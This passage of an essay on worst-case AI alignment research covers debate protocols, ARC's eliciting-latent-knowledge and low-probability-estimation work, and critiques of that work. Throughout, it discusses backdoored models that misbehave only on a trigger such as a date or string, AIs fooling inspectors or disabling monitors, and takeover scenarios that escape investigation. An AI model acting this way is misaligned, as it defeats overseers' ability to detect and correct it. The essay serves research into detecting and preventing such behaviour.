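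The proof assigns no probabilities to the losses, so it holds even if an opponent who knows the algorithm and all the weights chooses them, as long as the opponent commits to the losses before the company's random pick. The pick has to be random. If two monitors always disagree and the company chooses between them by a fixed rule, an opponent can make the company wrong in all 10,000 rounds. One of the two monitors must have been right at least half the time, so the regret is at least 5,000.

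The company gives up any assurance that the result is good. If the best monitor is wrong 9,000 times, the bound allows the company 9,107 mistakes. In the SmartVault, ten monitors watching the same video would all accept the photograph of the diamond, and a company with zero regret would still lose the diamond.

The bound also depends on conditions that may not hold for a powerful AI. The company has to learn the true losses, but the difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge is that people can't tell which answers were wrong. The company also has to survive its mistakes. The bound counts 107 extra errors as equally bad, but an AI might need only one of them to disable the monitors. Finally, the bound compares the company with the best monitor on the same sequence of events. If an early mistake changes what happens later, a company that had followed the best monitor from the start might have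 faced a much easier sequence.

### Estimating accuracy without any labels

Researchers can keep the original goal and be pessimistic about only some of the facts, an approach sometimes called partial specification. In 2016, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang tried this for estimating a model's error rate on unlabelled data that may be very different from its training data. This can't be done without further assumptions, since any labels are possible. They assumed that the input has separate parts that are independent of one another once the true label is fixed, and made almost no other assumption about how the data might have changed.

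A simplified version shows why that can be enough. Suppose three detectors each report whether a diamond is in a vault, and their mistakes are independent. Detector i is right with probability (1 + a_i)/2, whichever answer is true. Two detectors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 + a_i a_j)/2.

Anyone can measure how often the detectors agree without knowing where the diamond is. Suppose detectors 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. Then a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32 and a₂a₃ = 0.24, so

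a₁² = (0.48 × 0.32)/0.24 = 0.64.

If the detectors are better than chance, a₁ is 0.8, so detector 1 is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 80% and 70% of the time. Without that assumption, the same agreement rates would also fit detectors that are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

The calculation works for any pattern of thefts, so it is a worst-case method in most respects, but it relies completely on the detectors making independent mistakes. Suppose each detector is right 80% of the time, but a shared blind spot fools all three in 15% of cases, and in the rest each is wrong independently about 6% of the time. Any two of them then agree about 91% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 95%. This underestimates the error rate by a factor of four, and the agreement rates don't reveal the problem. Someone who hacks all the cameras at once creates this kind of shared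 mistake.

Steinhardt later said that the statistical assumptions were not really reasonable and that the method was far too brittle in practice. His experience suggests that making few assumptions can be more dangerous than making many if the whole result depends on one that is often false.

### Debates that nobody can follow to the end

Work on AI debate also proves its results under an added assumption, but less goes wrong when the assumption fails. Two AIs debate a hard question and keep narrowing their disagreement until the human judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that depends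 on a software library. The judge then only has to check which version of the library is in use.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved in 2018 that such debates let a judge settle problems far beyond the judge's own ability, but their proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Without it, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it had turned up in experiments.

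Suppose two debaters are asked whether a very large number is prime, and it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. To find out, they would have to factor the number, and the security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on nobody being able to do that efficiently. If only one range contains a factor and each round divides the chosen range into ten again, an honest debater who guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right five times in a row.

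Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. One AI is the prover and the other is the estimator:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the question into smaller claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks one smaller claim to examine next and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
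4. They continue with that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses the same number. Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false, neither side knows which, and the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which has probability 0.9, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false, which has probability 0.1. The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the prover gains nothing on average from a mistake that neither side can find.

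The same rule creates a difficulty for an honest prover. Suppose all ten claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and insist that one of them is false. The honest prover knows they are all true, but gains only 0.1 for exposing an estimator who has rejected a sound argument. With a thousand claims, the gain would be 0.001.

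### What the stability assumption buys

The added assumption is that good arguments are not so delicate. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. A conclusion that needs all ten of its claims has ρ = 10. But if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do, about a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An estimator who wants to deny this conclusion has to give each favourable study about a 25% chance of being wrong, and the prover gains much more by exposing doubts that large than by exposing small ones.

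If the argument is stable and the prover can answer all the smaller claims, an honest prover can guarantee an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. Even without stability, the theorem guarantees that for any prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average score close to the proportion of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1). So when stability fails, the protocol tends to reject correct answers, but a dishonest prover does not benefit. This is a much better failure than that of the three detectors, whose estimated accuracy rose when they were no longer independent.

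The proof that such an estimator exists describes a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the estimator's probabilities, each time in response to a test that can still tell them from the truth. A regret bound limits how many adjustments the procedure can make before no such test is left. Nobody could run this procedure, because it requires the true answers, so real training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

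In the proof, the size of the estimator grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so the estimator's computation is comparable to the prover's only if the prover makes few claims at a time. A trained estimator might need less, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Another theorem in the paper concerns what training should converge to. For the prover to be right on more than 95% of questions, with ρ = 4 and five levels of debate, each assumption (that the prover can answer the smaller claims, and that the argument is stable) must hold on all but about one question in 410,000. The prover could still be wrong on the remaining questions. Because the guarantee is an average over a distribution of questions, it would permit the coding assistant that inserts a security hole only when it sees one particular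 string. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that an average-case result is unavoidable here, but have not proved it.

Their July 2026 version also corrects the main theorem. The 2025 version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one claim is true given the others, and the proof did not work. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the definition and became co-authors. As with the SSH proofs, the error lay in an assumption that looked like a technicality, but this time other theorists found it within about a year, before anyone depended on the protocol.

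Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs are usually not stable, because one false step can invalidate the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They assume that the human judge answers the final small questions correctly, and leave systematic human errors to future work.

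### Assuming that people can copy a rival's strategy

In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a similar step for when he has run out of ideas and all his algorithms look doomed. He examines the failure stories in more detail, and may then add an assumption about the world that seems to make alignment possible and discard any story that violates it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources and aligned AIs could do something equivalent.

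Without this assumption, a breaker could accept that a method produces helpful, competitive AIs and still describe a future in which people lose because some unaligned rival has an advantage that no helpful AI can match. The assumption rules out this large class of failure stories, so the builder can concentrate on making aligned AIs as capable as unaligned ones, which Christiano's competitiveness requirement already covers.

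The assumption could easily be false in some cases. An AI that doesn't need to breathe could threaten to poison the air, and people could not make an equally useful threat. If the assumption is false, a method could pass every round of the builder-breaker game and people could still lose control. Stating the assumption gives critics something definite to dispute and gives people who work on policy a list of advantages they would need to deny to unaligned AIs, but it doesn't make the assumption safer.

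### Adding noise to the worst case

When the bad cases seem very unusual, computer scientists can also let an adversary choose any input, then alter that input slightly at random. The idea comes from linear programming, where the best total that satisfies a set of linear constraints lies at a corner of the region they enclose.

George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges and improves the total at each step. It is still one of the most widely used tools for planning supplies and schedules. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts told Quanta Magazine, "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast" (*Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize*, 2025).

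In 1972, however, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it is hopelessly slow. A small version has two quantities, x and y. The limits are that x lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0.1x and 1 − 0.1x. The aim is to make y as large as possible. The corners are

(0, 0), (1, 0.1), (1, 0.9) and (0, 1).

From (0, 0), the method could go straight to the best corner, (0, 1). But y also increases at every step of the longer route through all four corners, so the method could take that route instead. With d quantities there are only 2d limits but 2^d corners, and on a suitably stretched version of the problem, Dantzig's rule for choosing the next corner leads through every one. For d = 50, this would take about 36 years on a computer that took a million steps a second. Other people found similar bad cases for almost every fixed rule.

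Average-case analysis offered a more cheerful picture, since several researchers proved that the method is fast on various kinds of random problems. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, thought this unconvincing, because real problems may look nothing like random ones. They proposed a mixture of the two. If C(x) is the running time on input x, the smoothed running time is

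max over x of E[C(x + σg)],

where g is random noise from a bell curve, scaled to the size of the input, and σ controls how much of it there is. With no noise this is the worst case. With so much noise that the original input hardly matters, it is an average case. For small σ it is a worst case over neighbourhoods instead of single points, so an algorithm passes unless some whole neighbourhood is bad.

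Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method passes, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size and of 1/σ. Their powers were enormous, and later researchers reduced them. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* has the most recent of these bounds:

| Year of bound | Dependence on the noise | Effect on the bound of halving the noise |
|---|---|---|
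| 2001 | σ^(−30) | about a billion times larger |
| 2023 | σ^(−3/2) | 2.8 times larger |
| 2025 | σ^(−1/2) | 1.4 times larger |

*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) also proves that no simplex method can depend much less on the noise than this.

The weakness of smoothed analysis is that it assumes random noise in the input. Real data contain measurement errors, but they also contain many exact zeros, which random noise would destroy. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) avoids this problem by studying commercial programs, which shift the limits slightly themselves as one of many tricks to keep the method from stalling. Because the algorithm adds the noise, the resulting bound holds for arbitrary inputs, though it is small only if the problem is well scaled.

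Noise might help with some alignment problems in the same way, but only if the bad cases are isolated, and in the SmartVault they aren't. The honest reporter and the human simulator agree on every easy scenario, so they also agree on slightly altered easy scenarios, and a little noise in the training data would not separate them. Noise is also weak protection against an AI that searches for harmful plans, because the AI can look for a plan that still works after a small disturbance.

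### Two worst-case results in one week

Until November 2026, theorists could still hope that some cleverer rule would make the simplex method fast on every problem without any noise. Such a rule could exist only if a reasonably short path of edges connected any two corners of every region. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that a path of at most n − d edges is always enough in a region with n flat sides in d dimensions. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a 43-dimensional region that has 86 sides and needs at least 44 steps. That is only one more than the conjecture allows, and *A Curved-Path Refinement of the Kalai--Kleitman Diameter Bound* (2026), from September, states that all counterexamples known at the time violate the conjecture only slightly. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n and d, was still open. Gil Kalai had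 led an open online collaboration that tried to settle it in 2010.

OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November, as Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The disproof shows that some regions have corners so far apart that every rule for walking along the edges takes too long. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, points out that even a method that could jump across faces of moderately many dimensions in a single step would be too slow.

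Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. According to the answer she got from an AI system, the smallest region in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits. Real programs also don't walk from exact corner to exact corner, and when noise shifts the limits, the method provably runs in polynomial time, which means time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The disproof therefore shows that this noise, which engineers had already found useful, gives a provable advantage over any method without it.

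On the same day, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps it takes is at most a fixed power of the number of quantities and limits, however many digits the data contain. Leonid Khachiyan had found an algorithm with a weaker guarantee in 1979, seven years after Klee and Minty's examples. Its number of steps could grow with the number of digits, and it could not compete with the simplex method in practice. Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method of 1984, which moves through the middle of the region, was competitive and had the same kind of guarantee as Khachiyan's.

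Nimrod Megiddo defined the stronger goal in 1983, and for decades researchers reached it only for restricted problems, such as those whose constraints involve only small numbers, which Éva Tardos's algorithm solves. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (October 2026) still describes the general question as unresolved. It also recounts earlier proofs that no path-following method, a class that includes the main interior-point methods, can be strongly polynomial.

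Theorists ruled out the traditional simplex method and its main alternative, but the problem turned out to have a worst-case solution. It would have been wrong to infer from the failure of the best-known methods that the goal was impossible. That is encouraging for Christiano, whose breakers have so far defeated particular families of methods but have not proved anything about all methods. But a company that refused to use the simplex method in 1972 because of its worst case would also have made a mistake, because it would have waited twelve years for a competitive alternative.

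Alignment differs most from the simplex method in the consequences of being wrong. A slow run of the simplex method wastes time, and people can check the final answer, so industry could rely on it for decades without a complete guarantee. Developers who rely on stability, independence or noise to control a powerful AI may not discover that their assumption was false until after the AI has acted. Christiano's reason for wanting a worst-case method still applies, even if a weaker guarantee is the best they can get for now.

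## What has worst-case research at the Alignment Research Center achieved since 2021?

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work is the longest test so far of worst-case alignment research, and it began with fairly hopeful forecasts. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50%. In the ELK report that December, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would be well on the way to solving the problem, or at least understand why it was so difficult.

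After five years, ARC has no method that survives the builder-breaker game. The prize contest of early 2022 did not produce a reporter that people could trust to tell them about tampering they cannot detect. ARC has since dropped most of the training methods in the report and now works on a different problem, for which it can more easily tell whether an idea works.

### From honest answers to explanations

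The new problem is to explain why a network behaves as it does. In the SmartVault, the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, the camera still shows a diamond, but for a different reason. If developers could explain the normal case, they could check whether the same explanation covered a new one. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It would let developers notice the tampering without first matching the network's concepts to human ones.

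ARC wants explanations in the form of mathematical arguments that a computer could find and use, even if no person could read them. It calls these arguments heuristic because they can rely on reasonable but unproven assumptions.

Number theorists use such arguments about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². Summing these probabilities gives an estimate of about 2.59 million pairs below a billion, but the true count is 3,424,506. The estimate is too low because the two events are related. If n is odd, for example, so is n + 2. Correcting for this and for similar effects of divisibility by 3, 5 and other primes multiplies the estimate by about 1.32 and brings it within 0.03% of the true count.

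ARC hopes that all surprising behaviour is like this. Its "no-coincidence principle" is the conjecture that whenever a simple estimate makes a calculation's result look very unlikely, the result has a structural reason, and adding that reason to the estimate corrects it.

### Estimating the chance of something nobody has seen

One use for such explanations is low probability estimation, or estimating how often a model would do something too rare to find by running it. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that silently checks whether it is 2032 yet and behaves well until then. Testers could change the dates on the news articles they show it, but a capable model might detect that other details didn't fit.

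With a good estimator, the testers could randomise the details they were unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a few of the possible inputs would convince the model. They would not need to produce a convincing fake themselves. Suppose the harmful behaviour needs three neurons to fire together, and each fires on 1 input in 1,000. If they fire independently, all three fire on 1 input in a billion. A million test runs would almost certainly never trigger the behaviour, but each neuron would fire about a thousand times, and the estimator could use the weights to work out what all three would do together. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of the behaviour.

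An audience member asked how anyone would find a distribution of inputs that contained the trigger. Hilton replied that any adversarial training requires people to think of plausible situations, and that randomising enough details makes this easier. That seems right for dates and presidents, but it wouldn't help with a trigger that depended on something nobody had thought to vary.

### The 2024 experiments

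In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several estimation methods on small language models with one, two or four layers and roughly a million parameters. They fed the models sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), each chosen independently at random. The stand-in for a catastrophe was the model ranking one particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next.

The researchers chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measured these probabilities by running the models about a billion times. Each estimation method had only enough computing power for about 100,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

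Their best method for using a model's internals splits the activity in its last hidden layer into two parts, a and b, and assumes that they are independent. Suppose the model produces the target output only when a and b are both unusually large, and each is large in 1 sample out of 10,000. The true probability is then 1 in 100 million. In 100,000 samples there will be about ten large values of a and ten of b, but probably no sample where both are large. Pairing every a with every b gives 10 billion combinations, about 100 of which have two large values, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in 100 million.

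A computer can count the winning combinations without checking each one. The first part varies along a single direction, so for each b the winning values of a lie in one interval, and sorting the values makes them quick to count. The independence assumption matters more, because if large values of a and b never occurred together, the true probability would be zero but the method would still estimate 1 in 100 million.

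The main competing methods used importance sampling, which samples the rare event more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose the model outputs the target only when two particular tokens appear, each with probability 1 in 10,000. The sampler could raise both probabilities to 1 in 10, so that the model outputs the target 1% of the time, and give each of those outputs a weight of (1/1,000)², or one millionth. The estimate is then 1% of one millionth, or 1 in 100 million, which matches the original probability. Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose which tokens to make more common. A second version moved from one input to another by swapping tokens, favouring swaps that seemed likely to bring the model closer to outputting the target.

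They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. Ordinary squared error would be close to 0 for all three, because the probabilities are so small.

The two importance-sampling methods did best. The method that split the last layer came next, ahead of two simpler baselines, one of which in effect guessed the same number every time. Looking inside the model therefore helped, but less than searching for inputs did. The experiment was a fairly weak test of ARC's larger idea, because the layer-splitting method used only the last layer. Another questioner asked in what sense that method looked inside the model at all, and Hilton agreed that the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the earlier layers.

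Hilton still expects that searching for inputs on which a model misbehaves will fail in the worst case. A model could misbehave only when a cryptographic hash function turns its input into a long string of zeros. The function is easy to compute, but finding such an input may take unreasonably long. It is still possible to estimate how common these inputs are by treating the function's output as random.

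### The matching sampling principle

ARC then moved to simpler networks and a more exact goal. It wants "mechanistic" estimates, which it defines only roughly, as estimates made without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Low loss on 100 random inputs does not count as evidence of low average loss, because a deceptive model would also do well on the inputs that people check. The same restriction applies to the parts of a model, since deception could lie in how harmless-looking parts work together.

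ARC conjectures that, for any network design and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over random networks of that design. If this conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is true, giving up this kind of inference need not make estimates worse.

The Alignment Research Center explains the difference between the two kinds of estimate with a problem about prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(10) = +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The problem is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers up to N = 2^30, which is about a billion.

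Someone who samples m of these numbers would estimate the average by adding up their values of λ and dividing by m. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that +1 and −1 are about equally common and that knowing the value for one number doesn't help predict the value for another, so its first estimate of the average is 0. Checking a number replaces the estimate of 0 for that term with its actual value and leaves the other estimates unchanged. After checking m numbers, the estimator therefore adds up the same values as the sampler but divides by N.

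Suppose both methods check 10,000 numbers and find 5,100 values of +1 and 4,900 of −1. The sampler's estimate is 200/10,000, or 0.02. The mechanistic estimate is 200/2^30, or about 0.0000002. If the assumptions are right, the typical error is about 0.01 for the sampler and about 0.00003 for the mechanistic estimate. In general, the mechanistic error is smaller by a factor of √(N/m), which is about 328 here.

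The mechanistic estimator's advantage comes entirely from its assumptions. If 60% of the values were really +1, the true average would be 0.2. Sampling would soon reveal this, but the mechanistic estimate would stay close to 0 until the estimator had checked a large share of the billion numbers. ARC answers that the imbalance would then have some reason, which someone could give the estimator as "advice".

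Both assumptions have good grounds in this example. Mathematicians have proved that the two values are equally common in the long run. When ARC published the example in June 2026, it noted that the independence assumption was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The hypothesis implies the part of the independence assumption that matters here, which is that the sum of λ up to N grows hardly faster than √N, as it would for independent coin tosses.

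### Random networks, wide and deep

ARC's best result so far concerns the multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and replaces any negative results with 0:

h_ℓ = max(W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1), 0).

The task is to take a network with random weights and estimate its average output when the inputs come from a standard bell curve.

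Calculation can be more efficient than sampling, even for a single neuron. If the neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by sampling would take about 340,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.001. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many outputs from the previous layer, and such sums roughly follow bell curves too. A program can therefore calculate the averages, spreads and correlations of one layer from those of the previous layer, without running the network on any input. For more accuracy, it can also track how lopsided the distributions are. ARC calls this method cumulant propagation because statisticians call the quantities it tracks cumulants.

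Wilson Wu and colleagues at ARC found versions of this method that beat sampling for wide networks. But ARC acknowledged in 2026 that these versions break down as networks get deeper, probably because each layer's small errors feed into the next. ARC was very confident that better methods existed, so it started a contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions.

Entrants wrote programs that received a network's weights and a fixed amount of computation. The programs could use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd counted arithmetic operations instead of seconds, so that faster hardware gave no advantage. ARC strongly expected the best possible programs to be mechanistic.

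Which methods did best in the early rounds depended on the depth of the networks. In the warm-up round, where the networks had 8 hidden layers, the leading entries seemed to combine versions of ARC's own method with small trained networks. Phase 1 used networks of the same width with 32 layers, and allowed enough computation for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling.

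Most entrants kept their methods private, so it is hard to learn much about them. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

The contest suggests that finding a better estimator for deep networks is hard, even with prize money and AI systems helping the entrants, though a contest of about six weeks can't refute the conjecture that one exists. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, explicitly to give ARC's style of method a better chance. Success in Phase 2 would therefore be little evidence that such methods can handle deeper networks.

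### Trained networks and the need for advice

Random networks don't do anything useful, so people want to understand trained ones, but ARC can't yet explain even very small trained networks. It has published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One of them has 432 parameters. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he came back to lead the organisation, Christiano told a commenter that explaining these models "would be a huge milestone for us". He doesn't think other interpretability methods can explain them either.

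The commenter replied that they had already done it, and posted an AI-written summary in which the calculated accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly matched a sampled estimate of 95.3019%. Independent estimates would rarely agree so closely unless the sampling used tens of billions of runs, so the calculation may have reused the same samples. The code is private, so the claim is difficult to assess.

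Trained networks are hard for ARC's estimators because training gives the networks structure that random ones lack. ARC wants to supply this structure to the estimators as advice. For example, 900 heads in 1,000 coin tosses is extremely unlikely from a fair coin but typical of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so the advice would be the 90% figure. Similarly, ARC hopes to describe a trained network as a typical example of a more specific kind of network, and then use estimators that work for typical examples.

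The advice for a large network would be far longer. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, had no training data, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed has all the information needed to reproduce its network. But that program takes as long to run as the original training. ARC suggests that the right advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. It concedes that these ideas are half-baked, that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

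ARC hopes to get around obfuscation by collecting the advice during training, recording each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. This would limit the method's uses, because somebody who downloaded a finished model, or didn't trust the company that trained it, would have no record to work from.

### What became of the worst case

In the notation used earlier, ARC set out in 2021 to find a method a with f(a, t) ≥ c for every condition t in T. Its current theorems and experiments mostly concern averages over random weights, a much weaker standard. Trained networks are so unusual among random ones that an estimator could be wrong about every network ever trained and still have a tiny average error. The advice has to make the estimator accurate on trained networks, and it is the part of the plan that ARC understands least.

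However, ARC hasn't become more optimistic about how AI systems generalise. Christiano wants a method that would work even if every competitive way of training a capable AI produced one that games its training. He says most other approaches are a bet that such gaming depends on details developers can easily adjust. He also still requires methods to be competitive, and is prepared to give up on any explanation technique that scales worse than training.

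So T still includes the most unfavourable facts about generalisation, but the plan now depends on two other claims about the world, which Christiano calls bets. One is that everything a network does has a good explanation. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. He thinks the first is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising calculations eventually. He gives the second less than even odds. If it is false, ARC's method fails because of the sort of unknown fact that a worst-case method was supposed to withstand.

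### A former researcher's doubts

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of the full plan. ARC told its blog readers about his posts setting out the obstacles.

The problem that worried Matolcsi most concerns facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words appear in that order in its training data. The deeper reasons lie in American history, so an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But if the explanation can also include as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi could not see how to decide which facts may be left unexplained.

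He also saw a danger in explaining too much. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the connection between them. A search that rewarded deeper explanations could use its whole budget deriving Newton's theory of gravity and never find the deception.

A third problem comes from explaining things by their purpose. People reasonably expect to find food in a shop because competent staff are employed to stock the shelves. By the same reasoning, the SmartVault's camera shows a diamond because a competent AI is trying to make it show one, and this explanation holds whether the AI guards the diamond or tapes up a photograph.

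Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed in ways that answer much of this. ARC now intends to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to accept brute facts only about data that come from outside. For instance, ARC should be able to calculate how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing as many games as the same amount of computation would allow. Unlike "Obama follows Barack", which can be stated very briefly, "the model always behaves well" would not qualify as a brute fact about the data, because stating it precisely takes a description about as complicated as the model.

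He also thinks ARC no longer has to decide in advance which behaviours to explain. It now imagines a single explanation, about the same size as the model, that would work for all typical questions about the model. The estimator would work out unimportant details for as long as its computing budget allowed.

Learning about the data from samples doesn't break ARC's rule, because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look good to people. It can also be more efficient than running the model on samples and counting failures. Suppose a model fails whenever an input x is above 3, and x follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0. The true failure rate is 0.135%. Running the model on 1,000 inputs would produce one or two failures on average, and the estimated rate would have a typical error of about 86% of the true rate. Using the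 same inputs to estimate the mean, and then calculating how often x exceeds 3, would reduce the typical error to about 10%. But this depends on x following a bell curve, and ARC has spent little time on realistic data.

Christiano's answers make the plan clearer and easier to refute. As he acknowledged, they also make it look more ambitious, because they move most of the difficulty to its first step. Matolcsi called the search for such explanations daunting when ARC still hoped to explain only the parts that mattered. ARC now has to explain all of a network's learned structure, which it cannot yet do even for a network with 432 parameters.

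Christiano mostly agreed about the third problem. If an AI builds another AI to do its job, ARC's methods don't guarantee that the second will be aligned. He thinks ARC can only give AIs doing research the same help it tries to give human researchers.

### Would good explanations be enough?

Even with a perfect estimator, developers would have to choose what to estimate. Christiano would not expect the estimator to report that a model was trying to seize power. Developers could instead use it to estimate how likely it was that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and that probability should jump when a takeover attempt began.

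It would not jump if the AI could take over in a way that even an investigation would miss, which is the same difficulty as the photograph over the camera. Christiano suggests asking what people would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks this would deal with most of the problem but would still be far from foolproof. Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to close this gap by detecting when things look good for the wrong reasons. ARC has mostly set it aside for now because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture. The problem ARC set out to solve in 2021 therefore remains unsolved, pending progress on the problem it took up afterwards.

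Another commenter objected that a complete account of a network's computation would not determine which of its actions served people's purposes, because that depends on what those people meant and on the circumstances. ARC partly concedes this in its overview, where it describes the choice of what to align an AI to as the most neglected part of the agenda.

### Christiano's odds in 2026

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend them to models trained on real data, and answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. His 2021 estimate of 25 to 50% is not directly comparable, because it was for an algorithm that only had to look sound on paper rather than work on real networks, and it had no deadline.

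Christiano considers the gamble worthwhile because he sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is superhuman in most respects, and regards ARC's approach as the most promising single backup. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports Christiano's view that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Allowing for everything that could go wrong, he estimates that ARC's next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

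He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. The search that began in 2021 had no comparable test, because failing to find a method one year didn't rule out finding one the next.

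## Is it better to start from experiments on present AI systems?

In 2021, Steinhardt objected that most worst-case assumptions make a problem impossible. He was more optimistic that many assumptions based on experiments would hold all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Another commenter in that discussion thought it more useful to solve today's problems and then try to do the same tomorrow.

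Both suggestions shrink T, the set of conditions under which a method has to work. If evidence makes a condition unlikely, researchers drop it, which can turn an impossible problem into a manageable one. But the guarantee then depends on the evidence, and if the next generation of models differs from the last, the true condition may be one they dropped.

Most alignment work already starts from experiments on present systems. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 people work full time on "iterative alignment", which means training a model, looking at its behaviour and adjusting the training. The figure is rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. The review also lists assumptions behind this work, including that progress is generally smooth, that models find it hard to deceive people at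 the first attempt, and that they learn roughly human concepts. A breaker in Christiano's game could reject any method that relies on one of these assumptions, because it is easy to tell a plausible story in which the assumption is false.

### Which results carry over to stronger models?

Some experimental results should keep holding as models improve. In *My research methodology*, Christiano gives the example of an alignment method that might work only if a certain task, such as modelling some aspect of human preferences, is easy enough for models. If the models of 2021 could do it, later ones probably can too.

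Results about what models can't do are much less durable. If a model fails to fool its inspectors, that is reassuring about that model, but a more capable successor might succeed.

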